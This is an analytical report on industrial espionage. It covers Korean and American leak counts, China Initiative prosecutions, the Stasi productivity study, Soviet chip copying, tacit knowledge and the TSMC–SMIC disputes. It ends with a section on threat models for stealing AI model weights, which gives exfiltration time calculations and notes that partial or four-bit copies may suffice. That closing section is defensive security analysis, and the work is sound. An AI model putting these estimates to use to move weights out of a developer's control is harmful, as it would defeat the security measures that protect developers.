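South Korea's National Intelligence Service detected 107 leaks of industrial technology to other countries between 2021 and 2025, 40 of which concerned chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nearly 4 in 10 Korean industrial technology leaks involve semiconductors* (2026). The yearly totals varied little (22, 20, 23, 23 and 19), according to VietnamPlus' *Hàn Quốc phát hiện 107 vụ rò rỉ công nghệ công nghiệp*. The published totals count cases the agency believes it found, whether or not anyone faced charges, and do not separate insiders from hackers.

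The police count rose by 45.5 per cent in 2025 to 179 cases with 378 suspects, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China linked to over half of Korea's outbound technology leaks last year* (2026), but 146 of those cases stayed within South Korea. Of the 33 that involved other countries, 18 concerned China and five concerned chips. Chips therefore make up 15 per cent of the police's foreign cases, compared with 37 per cent of the intelligence service's cases. Part of the gap may arise because the intelligence service monitors leaks abroad while the police investigate crimes.

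Current or former employees were responsible for 148 of the 179 cases in the police figures. The true share of insiders could be higher, depending on how the police classify suppliers' staff. In 2019 an employee of Mujin Electronics, which supplied SK hynix, entered the chip-maker's factory with a USB drive hidden in a sock. The employee saved images of process recipes from the control screen of a cleaning machine and emailed them to someone at CXMT. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China linked to three quarters of Korea’s chip tech leaks* describes the case and reports that the court suspended the employee's eight-month sentence.

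According to the same article, South Korean courts ruled on 90 defendants in 24 chip cases over 20 years. They sent 44 to prison, gave 44 suspended sentences, fined one and acquitted one. Eighteen of the 24 cases had links to China. The intelligence service, by comparison, detected 40 chip cases in only five years. Some of those may be too recent for a verdict, but others may have been too weak to prosecute, and the low acquittal rate doesn't reflect cases that never went to court.

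### American investigations and the CSIS list

In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese government attempts to steal information or technology. These investigations concern suspected theft, by hacking as well as by insiders. Very few lead to charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law that created both federal offences of trade secret theft. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) found that prosecutors charged an average of 16.3 people a year in the first three years of the first Trump administration. Some investigations may lead to other charges, and counterintelligence agents often want to identify an intelligence officer or stop a recruitment attempt without going to court.

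Counting only charges of economic espionage would also miss some thefts with state support. Lifhits points out that prosecutors sometimes charge people who received Chinese state funding with theft of trade secrets alone. The same method would also overcount, because it would include seven economic espionage charges on which the judge later acquitted Ding.

CSIS, a research institute in Washington, lists 224 publicly reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. The list combines hacks, arrests, charges and convictions. CSIS states as fact that the Pangang group tried to steal DuPont's process, although the Justice Department dropped its case against Pangang in 2026. About 46 per cent of the incidents involved hacking, which CSIS also lists separately. The rest include intelligence officers and influence operations as well as insiders. The list leaves out smuggling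 and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits against Chinese entities, so it is a poor measure of the total harm to American companies.

### What detected cases leave out

All these counts depend on how many thefts occur and what share of them investigators find. Suppose insiders steal 100 secrets in a year and investigators find 20. The next year's count will be 29 if thefts rise to 145 and investigators still find a fifth of them, or if thefts stay at 100 and investigators find nine more. A 45 per cent rise in police cases fits either explanation. CSIS acknowledges the same problem in its own totals, which grew after 2009 while the American government was also becoming less reluctant to name China.

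Investigators catch careless thieves more easily than careful ones. If there were 100 of each, and investigators caught half of the careless thieves and one in 20 of the careful ones, 50 of the 55 cases would involve careless thieves. An employer who studied those cases would conclude that thieves are usually careless, even though half of all the thieves were careful. Ding drew Google's attention by pitching his company in public, and an engineer who told nobody might never have been counted.

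The selection problem leaves room for large claims about spies whom nobody has caught. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has said he is 90 per cent certain that there are spies inside the leading AI laboratories. This is an opinion, but it could be right even if nearly every employee is loyal. If the laboratories together have 10,000 employees with useful access, and each employee has the same independent chance of working for a state, the probability of at least one spy reaches 90 per cent when that chance is about 1 in 4,300.

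Better evidence would include messages like Xu's, access logs that match a known leak, or testimony from a defecting officer. A count of approaches that employees reported and refused would help too, though it would measure attempts, not successes. A former employee may know of incidents that never became public, but outsiders can't assess them until somebody describes them. The recordings at OpenAI are weak evidence because prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with eavesdropping.

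### Who American prosecutors charge

The selection problem also affects what the cases seem to show about nationality. If two groups of engineers steal equally often but investigators watch one twice as closely, the more closely watched group will account for two-thirds of the cases.

Kim, a lawyer working with the Committee of 100, an organisation of Chinese Americans that campaigns against discrimination, studied 276 defendants in 190 cases under the Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2020. Court records rarely give a defendant's race, so he inferred it from names. He counted 137 defendants with Western names, 104 with Chinese names and 25 with other Asian names. People with Chinese names made up 16 per cent of defendants before 2009 and a majority afterwards. Across the whole period, prosecutors said 46 per cent of defendants had stolen for someone in China and 42 per cent for an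 American person or business.

The rise since 2009 could reflect more theft for China, more attention to it, or both. Press coverage probably exaggerates the Chinese share, because the Justice Department issued press releases about 83 per cent of defendants with Chinese names and only 51 per cent of those with Western names.

Kim also found that 25 per cent of defendants with Chinese names were acquitted, had all charges dropped, or were convicted only of offences such as lying to investigators, compared with 11 per cent of defendants with Western names. The gap is consistent with prosecutors charging Chinese people on weaker evidence. It could also arise because economic espionage is harder to prove than ordinary theft, and 81 per cent of people charged with economic espionage were of Chinese descent. Some of the evidence may also be in China, out of prosecutors' reach.

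Kim found that prosecutors more often failed to convict defendants with Asian names. He writes that these defendants were more than twice as likely to be "falsely accused", but his data don't show that, and he accepts elsewhere that those who weren't convicted were not necessarily innocent. Convicted defendants of Chinese descent received 27 months in prison on average, against 12 for those with Western names, but he could not control for the value of what they stole. A second study, summarised in SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, also found more dismissals and acquittals for defendants with Chinese names and harsher sentences for those convicted. Both studies draw on prosecutions under the same law, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

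### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute theft, hacking and economic espionage for China. Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review built a database of its cases in 2021. They found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, though many cases were still open. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

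Prosecutors in many of the other cases accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese affiliations on grant forms, not of theft. Kim found that research institutions were the alleged victims in only 3 per cent of Economic Espionage Act cases. Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped every charge a year later. Samson (2026) reports in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* that a judge acquitted another academic, Anming Hu, in September 2021 after prosecutors failed to show that he had misled NASA.

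The department formally ended the initiative in February 2022. The attempt to revive it that Samson describes failed in January 2026, when House members removed the wording from a spending bill. Some lawyers think the programme has returned without its name. NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* describes a panel where a former federal prosecutor said scrutiny of researchers with ties to China had risen sharply, mostly without charges so far. Another lawyer said the authorities now preferred civil enforcement. If they are right, the number of criminal charges could fall while investigators question more people.

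### How scientists responded

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, reports a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of the respondents, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89 per cent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

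These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. The survey did not use a random sample, and worried people had more reason to answer. Xie and colleagues carried it out for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an organisation founded in response to Chen's arrest, and they warn that the likely biases exaggerate the initiative's effect. Thinking about leaving also does not mean that someone will leave. Fear had other causes besides the initiative, too. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67 per cent cited government investigations and 65 per cent cited anti-Asian violence.

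Xie and colleagues also tracked changes of address in more than 2.3 million scientific papers. Compared with 2005–2010, four to five times as many junior scientists were returning to China each year by 2018, and five to six times as many in most fields by 2021. Samson reports that 900 Chinese-born scientists left in 2010 and more than 2,600 in 2021, and says the initiative accelerated the loss. Some acceleration is plausible, but most of the rise came before the initiative began, while China was offering better laboratories and higher pay. The pandemic also disrupted careers and travel after 2019.

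Some evidence suggests that investigations have affected research itself. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Life scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less after the investigations began. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed had lost their funding for several years.

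### Should AI companies restrict access by nationality?

The case for keeping some foreign nationals away from an AI company's secrets rests on four claims:

1. A foreign state is trying to recruit insiders at AI companies.
2. It can persuade or coerce its own nationals more easily than other people.
3. Keeping those nationals away from secrets would reduce theft.
4. The reduction would be worth more than the talent and cooperation lost.

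Few people would dispute that some states want these secrets. There is little public evidence of intelligence officers recruiting inside AI companies, but Xu's pursuit of aviation engineers shows that China's intelligence service tries to recruit insiders, and AI is at least as attractive a target as aviation.

The claim about persuasion and coercion also has some support. CSIS writes that nationality, not ethnicity, predicts espionage. Chinese nationals often plan to return to China or have close relatives there, which gives officials something to offer or threaten. CSIS judges that Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruited. Lifhits adds that China aims its appeals at everyone, especially Chinese nationals and the diaspora. Neither source compares recruitment rates, so neither shows how much greater the risk is.

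The number of known cases is small compared with the number of people a rule based on nationality would cover. About 44 per cent of the 104 defendants with Chinese names in Kim's study were identified as Chinese nationals, which is roughly 46 people in 25 years. In 2020 alone, American universities awarded about 5,500 science and engineering doctorates to students from China, and Xie and colleagues estimate that 87 per cent of such graduates stay in the United States. The 46 defendants equal about 1 per cent of the graduates who stayed from that one year. Many thefts go undetected, and one theft of model weights could do enormous harm, so a company may reasonably worry about very small risks. But the rule would still fall almost entirely on people who would never steal anything.

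Whether such a rule would reduce theft depends on whom a state would recruit instead. A ban on Chinese nationals might have kept Ding away from Google's files. But in Taiwan and South Korea, Chinese firms have repeatedly recruited local engineers, and a ban on foreigners would have done little to prevent this. CSIS attributes 10 per cent of the incidents it counted to non-Chinese people, usually Americans recruited by Chinese officials. One was Noshir Gowadia, an American engineer who helped China with a cruise missile exhaust system and received at least $110,000.

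A state that knew of the ban would have more reason to approach employees whom the ban did not cover. Recruiting them might be harder, because an intelligence officer could not appeal to their patriotism or put pressure on relatives in the officer's country, so the ban could still prevent some thefts. But it could also make managers less careful about these employees.

The hardest claim to defend is that these gains would exceed the costs. Chinese students on temporary visas received 17 per cent of American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020. That figure is not specific to AI, but an AI company that excluded Chinese researchers from its most important work would lose many strong candidates, and some would go to a competitor.

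A few of the people a company drives away might go to the country it most fears. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, lost his career to accusations of Communist sympathies, although nobody charged him with a crime. He returned to China in 1955 and became known as the father of its rocketry. The AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu announced in 2019 that he would leave the University of California, Los Angeles for China, and later headed Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. People on Chinese social media credited the China Initiative with driving him out, but their posts are weak evidence of his own reasons. A company that drives such people away might prevent an unlikely theft but cause much of the same expertise to be transferred legally.

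The harm from restricting employees by nationality depends on how broad the rule is. Barring all Chinese nationals from research would be hard to justify on the present evidence. A company could instead limit access to model weights to the few people who need it, whatever their nationality. This would also protect the company against an American motivated by money. Employees with relatives in China might still face pressure that their colleagues do not, but they would probably be more willing to report it to an employer that had not treated them as suspects.

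## Archives and economic studies: what a state gains from stolen knowledge

Trials rarely show whether a country managed to make anything with the secrets it obtained, because they concern the thief, and the recipient's factories are usually beyond the court's reach. The best measurement comes from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence database survived the collapse of the state. Economists have used the database to compare what informants delivered with how East German industries performed afterwards.

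### Matching reports to industries

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated how much spying helped East Germany keep up with West Germany between 1970 and 1989. Their data, described in an earlier draft (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), come from the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, which logged 189,725 items of scientific and technical information from informants in the West. For each item, Stasi evaluators recorded the date, the source and a few keywords.

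Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 industries. A report tagged "IBM", for example, counted towards office appliances, computers and electronics. This placed 151,627 items in at least one industry, and about two-thirds of them concerned computers and electronics.

The database lists 2,968 informants, half of whom delivered four items or fewer. Many were mid-ranking engineers, including one at Texas Instruments. But the most productive source, code-named Froebel, worked at East Germany's embassy in Washington. The study therefore measures everything informants sent, not only material from company insiders.

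The outcome is total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and machinery. If two factories have the same workers and machines and one makes twice as much, its productivity is twice as high. The draft's main equation, in simplified form, is:

change in ln(W/E) = −0.049 × R + controls

W/E is an industry's West German productivity divided by its East German productivity, and the change in W/E covers the following three years. R is the number of reports that arrived in the previous three years per million euros of the industry's East German output. The controls include patent applications, the initial productivity gap, a constant for each industry and a constant for each year. The industry constants remove any steady advantage, such as permanent favour from planners, and the year constants remove shocks that hit every industry at once.

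R typically differed between observations by 1.4 (one standard deviation). Multiplying 1.4 by 0.049 gives 0.069, so in an industry with that many more reports, the West's lead after three years was about 7 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been.

### What the estimate means

The published article concludes that, without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. On the draft's figures, East German industry was about 35 per cent as productive as West German industry in 1989, and would have been about 30 per cent as productive without espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as productivity about 15 per cent higher than it would have been without espionage, and puts the gain at roughly €10 billion a year.

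Expressed in the same way, the estimate rose from about 6 per cent in the June 2017 draft to about 9 per cent in the version that the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* summarises. All three versions found a gain from the same archive, so the existence of a gain is better established than its size.

The Stasi's own estimate was also much lower. A former head of its science and technology section put the benefit at more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year by the end of the 1980s. The draft's estimate for 1988 was 7.3 billion West German marks, about 20 times as much at the unofficial exchange rate. The gap is odd, because an intelligence service has good reason to exaggerate its usefulness. The Stasi may have counted only direct savings, or the figure from the draft's equation may include growth that had other causes.

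### Did the reports cause the growth?

The main worry is that the Stasi may have concentrated on industries the government was already building up. New investment and stolen documents would then have arrived together, and the estimated effect of the documents would include the effect of the investment. Spying could also look less useful than it was. If West German firms in an industry were inventing a lot, informants would have had more to steal just as the West was pulling ahead.

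Glitz and Meyersson tried to get round this with two instrumental variables, sources of variation in the reports that should have been unrelated to the planners' current priorities. First, they predicted later reports from where informants already active in 1970 worked that year, since those placements could not have depended on what the government wanted in 1983. The coefficient changed from −0.049 to −0.066. Second, they used the disappearance of productive informants, who may have retired, lost their jobs or come close to exposure. This gave a coefficient of −0.121.

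Both methods have weaknesses. East Germany's leaders decided in the 1970s to become a world power in computing, and an informant already placed in a computer company may have become more productive because headquarters was asking for more. West German counterintelligence may also have worked hardest in the industries that were advancing fastest. Leaving out electronics altogether changed the main coefficient only to −0.043, which is more reassuring.

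The economists also checked whether the reports predicted changes in West Germany's productivity lead over 18 other countries, none of which received Stasi material. If the reports had merely tracked industries where West Germany was slowing down, those countries would have appeared to catch up too. They found no significant relationship for 17 of the 18. Luxembourg was a marginal exception, but chance alone would be expected to produce one or two such results.

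The draft covers only 16 industries. When it used yearly changes with all the controls, the effect was no longer statistically significant under a stricter test for small numbers of groups. The Stasi also obtained embargoed goods and samples. If smuggled machines reached the same factories at the same time as the documents, the machines may explain some of the gain.

The study reveals little about what victims lose. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* notes that a 2018 report, which put the European Union's losses from cybertheft at up to €60 billion, relied heavily on the German research. But the draft found no measurable effect on West German productivity. East and West German companies barely competed with each other, so an informant could help an East German factory without taking customers from its Western counterpart. Samsung and CXMT do compete, so the effect on the victim could be very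 different.

### Why most reports were of little use

From 1980 the Stasi graded many reports for quality. Only 2.8 per cent of the graded reports in the Glitz and Meyersson draft received the top grade, "very valuable", but these had by far the strongest link with later growth. Average and "valuable" reports, which made up most of the total, had no clear link. Reports with low grades also seemed to help, which suggests that the evaluators sometimes misjudged what a factory could use.

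Espionage helped most where East Germany was already close to the West in productivity. The draft divided the observations into four groups by the size of the productivity gap. The coefficient was −0.388 in the group with the smallest gap, −0.128 and −0.065 in the next two, and −0.032 in the group with the largest gap, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Engineers who already make something similar can understand a stolen document, test it and fit it to their own equipment. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity.

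East Germany's electronics industry received the most reports but remained far behind West Germany's. West German productivity in the industry was about 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The draft estimates that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage, so the spying slowed East Germany's relative decline but did not reverse it.

In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, the optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. By September 1988 informants had supplied manufacturing information, a sample chip and what the Stasi recorded as the technology for making it. The Stasi noted that several of the deliveries had "partly" met the request. According to OODA Loop, Kristie Macrakis, a historian of the Stasi, argues that industrial espionage reached its limit with this project.

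Espionage may also have weakened East Germany's own research. In the draft, an industry with 1.4 more reports per million euros of output later filed about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros, roughly half the East German average. Meyersson concluded that espionage is "a way to keep up" but not a way to become a world leader. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, however. A factory that builds on a stolen design may not want to describe it in a patent application, so filings could fall even if its engineers are working just as hard.

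### Soviet copies of Western chips

The Soviet Union made copying Western chips official policy. Boris Malin, a semiconductor specialist, returned from a year in the United States with an SN-51, an early Texas Instruments integrated circuit. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, ordered Malin and other engineers to copy it "one-for-one" within three months, according to a passage from Chris Miller's history *Chip War* quoted in The CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *In Russia, the Chips are Down* reports that the KGB set up a directorate in 1963 to steal technology abroad. Engineers at Zelenograd, the closed city where the Soviet Union concentrated its chip industry, wanted to develop their own design, but managers told them to drop it and copy a Texas chip, according to Asia Times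 (2022).

Miller argues in Big Think that the Soviets succeeded in copying but that copying kept them behind. For example, if the leading companies double the number of transistors on a chip every two years and a copier needs six years to get from a sample to mass production, even a perfect copy will have an eighth as many transistors as the newest chips when it goes on sale. The copier's engineers will also have spent those six years working out someone else's past decisions, while the leader's engineers were learning how to make the next ones.

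Engineers can also learn much less from a finished chip than from a process recipe. They can photograph its layers under a microscope and trace the circuit, but they cannot see the temperatures, gas flows and cleaning steps used to make it, or how many faulty chips the factory threw away. About half of the military secrets stolen in the Cold War were too advanced for Soviet planners to use, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. That figure is hard to verify, but it is consistent with the German finding that stolen information helps least where the gap is widest. Miller writes that by the 1980s the Soviet leadership believed it had lost the arms race because it could not produce the computing power for precision weapons.

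The failure had other causes besides copying. Miller also points to America's large civilian market, which paid for further research, and to its suppliers in Europe and Asia. The CIA also ensured that many of the chips the Soviets obtained were faulty. According to a Hoover Institution paper, American analysts mainly blamed failures inside the Soviet system, and studies looking for a large effect from export controls did not find one. Soviet designers might have fallen behind even without copying, since they would have had the same ministries, impure materials and lack of customers.

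Taiwan's industry also began with foreign technology. In the 1970s the American company RCA licensed a chip process to a Taiwanese state institute and trained the institute's engineers in RCA's factories. They could ask the people who ran the process why a step was there and what to do when it failed, which a Soviet engineer studying an SN-51 under a microscope could not do.

### French recruitment of British workers

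The French state had tried to solve this problem two centuries earlier by recruiting the workers themselves. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, by the historian John Harris, reconstructs its efforts from unpublished archives. Britain outlawed the recruitment of its skilled workers in 1719, but France kept bringing in key workers and acquiring British machines and methods. Artisans who defied the British ban risked losing their property, according to *Spy Vs Spy*.

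The best-known recruiter was John Holker, a textile finisher from Lancashire. He had fought in the failed rising of 1745 to restore the Stuarts to the British throne, escaped from prison and settled in France. French officials sent him back to England secretly in 1751 to find workers and collect samples. He used both to set up cotton manufacture at Rouen, and in 1755 the government made him inspector general of foreign manufactures. His son later toured British industry and wrote reports for the French.

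Holker knew the trade and the people in it, so he could judge whether a worker was skilled and a machine was working properly. An intelligence officer like Xu needs outside experts to make those judgments. The French government also gave successful recruits subsidies, privileges and titles, much as a modern talent programme might offer money and a laboratory.

The French found cotton manufacture much easier to transplant from Britain than steel or coke-smelted iron. They established it in Normandy with British workers and machines. The ironmaster William Wilkinson helped them build a modern ironworks at Le Creusot in the 1780s, but most French ironmakers went on using charcoal for decades.

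In *Essays in Industry and Technology in the Eighteenth Century England and France*, Harris argues that British industrial leadership rested on a range of new technologies built around coal. British furnace workers had grown up with coal and could judge a fire or a melt by sight, while French workers had learned to use wood. French workers could not learn from a drawing of an English furnace which coal to buy or when the steel was ready, and a single English foreman could not supply a whole region with experienced furnacemen. Harris's broader thesis, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *John R. Harris*, is that much of a nation's industrial genius lies with workers near the bottom of the hierarchy.

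These archives are better evidence of how France recruited people than of what it gained. Officials and recruiters wrote many of the surviving reports, and both had an interest in making their projects look useful. France might also have obtained some of the same techniques through ordinary trade and migration. But the difference between cotton and steel is hard to explain unless workers brought knowledge that drawings lacked.

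### Why a written description may not be enough

In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins began to study how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of laser that used gas at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had made it work in 1968 and announced it two years later. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) describes his interviews at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment was fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

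None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even when these included unpublished papers and internal reports. The successful laboratories had learned through visits and telephone calls, or by taking on someone who knew how to build one. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but gave up when it could not get the copy to operate.

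For one laser design, the source laboratory supplied equations for the curve of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible, and Collins thought that cooperation with others could have saved it perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The equations were correct, but a newcomer couldn't learn from them which details mattered.

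The inventors could not have written everything down, because they did not fully understand the laser. One said he had four theories of how it worked, all contradicting one another. Another laboratory's laser worked because of a property of its transformer that an experienced visitor noticed but nobody there had thought important. This knowledge is tacit, so a thief who copied every file in the laboratory would not have it.

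However, part of the difficulty was ordinary secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contained enough to show that you had done something, but never enough to let others do it. Scientists answered visitors' questions but did not volunteer other information. A stolen internal file would at least include details that scientists deliberately withheld, so a thief may do better than a reader of journals.

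Tacit knowledge can also become explicit. A later article on the laser gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. Before following it, an American laboratory telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material after the call. Collins did not claim that building a laser from documents was impossible, and seven physics laboratories are a small sample for judging chip factories. But he found something similar in a different experiment. Western scientists took 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality of sapphire, partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge, according to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000).

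He later added that nobody had built the laser with help only from a middleman. This is a problem for intelligence services, because a case officer is a middleman. Xu reduced the problem by bringing specialists to meet his guests, and hiring the engineer removes it.

### TSMC's lawsuits against SMIC

SMIC, China's largest contract chip-maker, acquired knowledge through both hiring and documents. Richard Chang founded it in Shanghai in 2000, after TSMC bought the Taiwanese chip company he ran. TSMC sued in California in December 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than 100 of its employees and asked some of them to bring trade secrets. In January 2005 SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years.

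TSMC went back to court in 2006, claiming that SMIC had broken the agreement and was still using its secrets. In November 2009 a California jury found in TSMC's favour. Before the court decided damages, SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and to give TSMC about 8 per cent of its shares, with an option on more. Chang resigned. The first settlement is weak evidence of theft, since companies settle for many reasons, but the verdict is stronger evidence because a jury heard the case.

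The staff and secrets probably helped SMIC start production quickly, but they did not make it TSMC's equal. TSMC began producing 28-nanometre chips in volume in 2011, and SMIC followed about four years later. A stolen process becomes outdated as its owner develops the next one, and the engineers who left TSMC in 2001 knew only the technology it had developed by then.

### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

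Liang Mong-song helped TSMC develop several generations of chips before he left in 2009. He then taught at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, and formally joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him, and Taiwan's courts eventually barred him from disclosing TSMC's secrets and from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, but no court convicted him of stealing files.

By early 2015 Samsung was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips with fin-shaped transistors, ahead of TSMC's comparable process. TSMC had given the court an expert comparison that found Samsung's transistors increasingly similar to its own. The similarity may come from secrets Liang remembered, but rivals can also lawfully study each other's chips, and engineers facing the same physics often choose similar solutions. Samsung already had thousands of skilled engineers and some of the world's best factories, so it was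 well placed to use whatever he brought.

SMIC is a better test of what one person can add, because it was much further behind. Liang became its joint chief executive in October 2017, and it began volume production of 14-nanometre chips about two years later. In December 2020 he submitted a resignation letter, though he ended up staying. In it he wrote that he had taken SMIC from 28 to 7 nanometres in a little over three years, work that normally took a decade or more. He was in a dispute with the board and had reason to stress his own importance, but the production dates make it hard to dismiss his contribution.

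Files could not easily have replaced Liang. A recipe for TSMC's 14-nanometre process would have given SMIC the settings for TSMC's machines, and SMIC would have had to adjust hundreds of steps for its own. An experienced leader knows which approaches have already failed, which measurements to trust and which problem to tackle first when too many chips are faulty. But SMIC also had public money, a large research staff and other engineers from Taiwan, so its progress can't be credited to Liang alone.

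Liang could not substitute for the machines either. SMIC printed its 14-nanometre chips with imported lithography equipment, mainly from ASML. TSMC and Samsung had moved to ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines for the finest patterns. SMIC had ordered one, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not let ASML deliver it. Liang wrote in his letter that SMIC had begun work on the most difficult parts of the 5- and 3-nanometre processes and was waiting for such a machine.

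SMIC made 7-nanometre chips without an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, and in 2023 the analysis company TechInsights found one of these chips in a Huawei phone. Skilled engineers partly made up for the missing machine by printing the finest layers in several passes with older equipment. Each extra pass takes time and adds chances for error, so the method tends to be more expensive and to spoil more chips.

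### What files, people and machines each carry

A stolen file is most useful to a recipient that already has most of the knowledge needed to produce it. A factory with similar machines and experienced staff, as CXMT had, can use a list of settings almost at once. Plans, prices, circuit layouts and model weights also keep most of their value when copied as files.

Finding faults, choosing experiments and training a workforce depend more on people. Holker's recruits took such skills to Rouen, and the laser builders acquired them through visits. One expert is not always enough, because some of the skill is spread across a team or a region's workers.

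Neither route alone is enough to transfer leading chip production. SMIC needed former TSMC engineers, a research staff able to learn from them, and machines it could not make. Even an engineer who remembered every setting for an extreme ultraviolet machine could not have used that knowledge in a factory without one.

The same theft can be worth very different amounts to different countries, or to one country at different times. A file that would have baffled Soviet engineers in Zelenograd in 1985 might save a Chinese chip-maker a year today, because its staff already run a process one or two generations behind. Lawful hiring and training make later thefts more useful, so the danger to companies from a single leaked file should grow as their rivals improve.

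## Threat models for model weights and training methods

A country that obtained the weights of a leading AI model might be running it within days, whereas SMIC needed former TSMC engineers, imported machines and years of work before it could use what it had learned from TSMC. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a finished model is just a large file on a server, and that a rival only has to steal that file to match the developer's money, staff and decades of work.

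The claim that AI secrets are easier to steal because nothing physical has to move depends on four premises:

1. The file contains the whole secret.
2. Someone can get the file out before the owner notices.
3. The thief's backer can run the model.
4. The model is still valuable when it arrives.

Like AI secrets, chip secrets can be stolen without removing a bulky object. Chen Li-ming photographed TSMC's with his phone, and a Samsung researcher allegedly copied process steps by hand. The larger difference is that the recipient of a stolen process recipe still needs a factory, the right machines and people who can run them.

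### What the file contains

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), largely supports the first premise. Weights are the product of a developer's computing power, training data and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Someone who steals the weights pays to run the model but not to train it.

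The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. RAND thinks a recipient might infer it from the structure of the weights. Architecture is harder to protect than weights because it is small and many engineers need to know it.

Having a model's weights is not enough to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, notes that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. But weights don't record the experiments that failed or the reasons for each choice. In this respect stolen weights resemble the Texas Instruments chip that Soviet engineers copied, but those engineers had to learn to manufacture the chip before they could make more, whereas anyone with a weight file can copy it for free.

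### Getting a terabyte out

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, as engineers call the individual numbers, and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to move it is:

time in seconds = size in bits ÷ speed in bits per second

Transferring one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second, the speed of a fast office connection. A limit of one megabit a second on outbound traffic extends that to about 93 days.

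A terabyte is a realistic size for a large model's weights. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released for anyone to download in 2025, has a trillion parameters stored mostly at one byte each, so its files total roughly a terabyte. RAND wrote in 2024 that leading models were reaching terabytes and would keep growing.

However, a thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that someone could copy only four bits of each weight and still have a model that performs decently. Many large models also contain specialised sections, only a few of which process any one token, so stealing even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous.

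| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Every weight, cut to four bits | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| One page of text | 3 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | About 0.02 seconds |

The times come from simple division, but it is uncertain how useful a partial copy would be. RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the actual file size, and says the field is too young for a firm answer.

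RAND's suggested limits are mostly much tighter than a megabit a second. One option lets approved researchers run any code on the weights, but allows only 400 kilobytes of results an hour to leave the server. That is about 890 bits a second, so extracting a terabyte would take about 285 years. For stronger protection, RAND suggests using hardware to limit the total data leaving the site each year to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights.

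For its highest level of protection, RAND recommends keeping weights on a completely isolated network and letting no more than 50 gigabytes leave each month. For a terabyte model, this limit is looser than the 5 per cent rule, since 125 gigabytes could leave in two and a half months. The protection comes mainly from requiring several people to approve each removal.

#### What a limit costs

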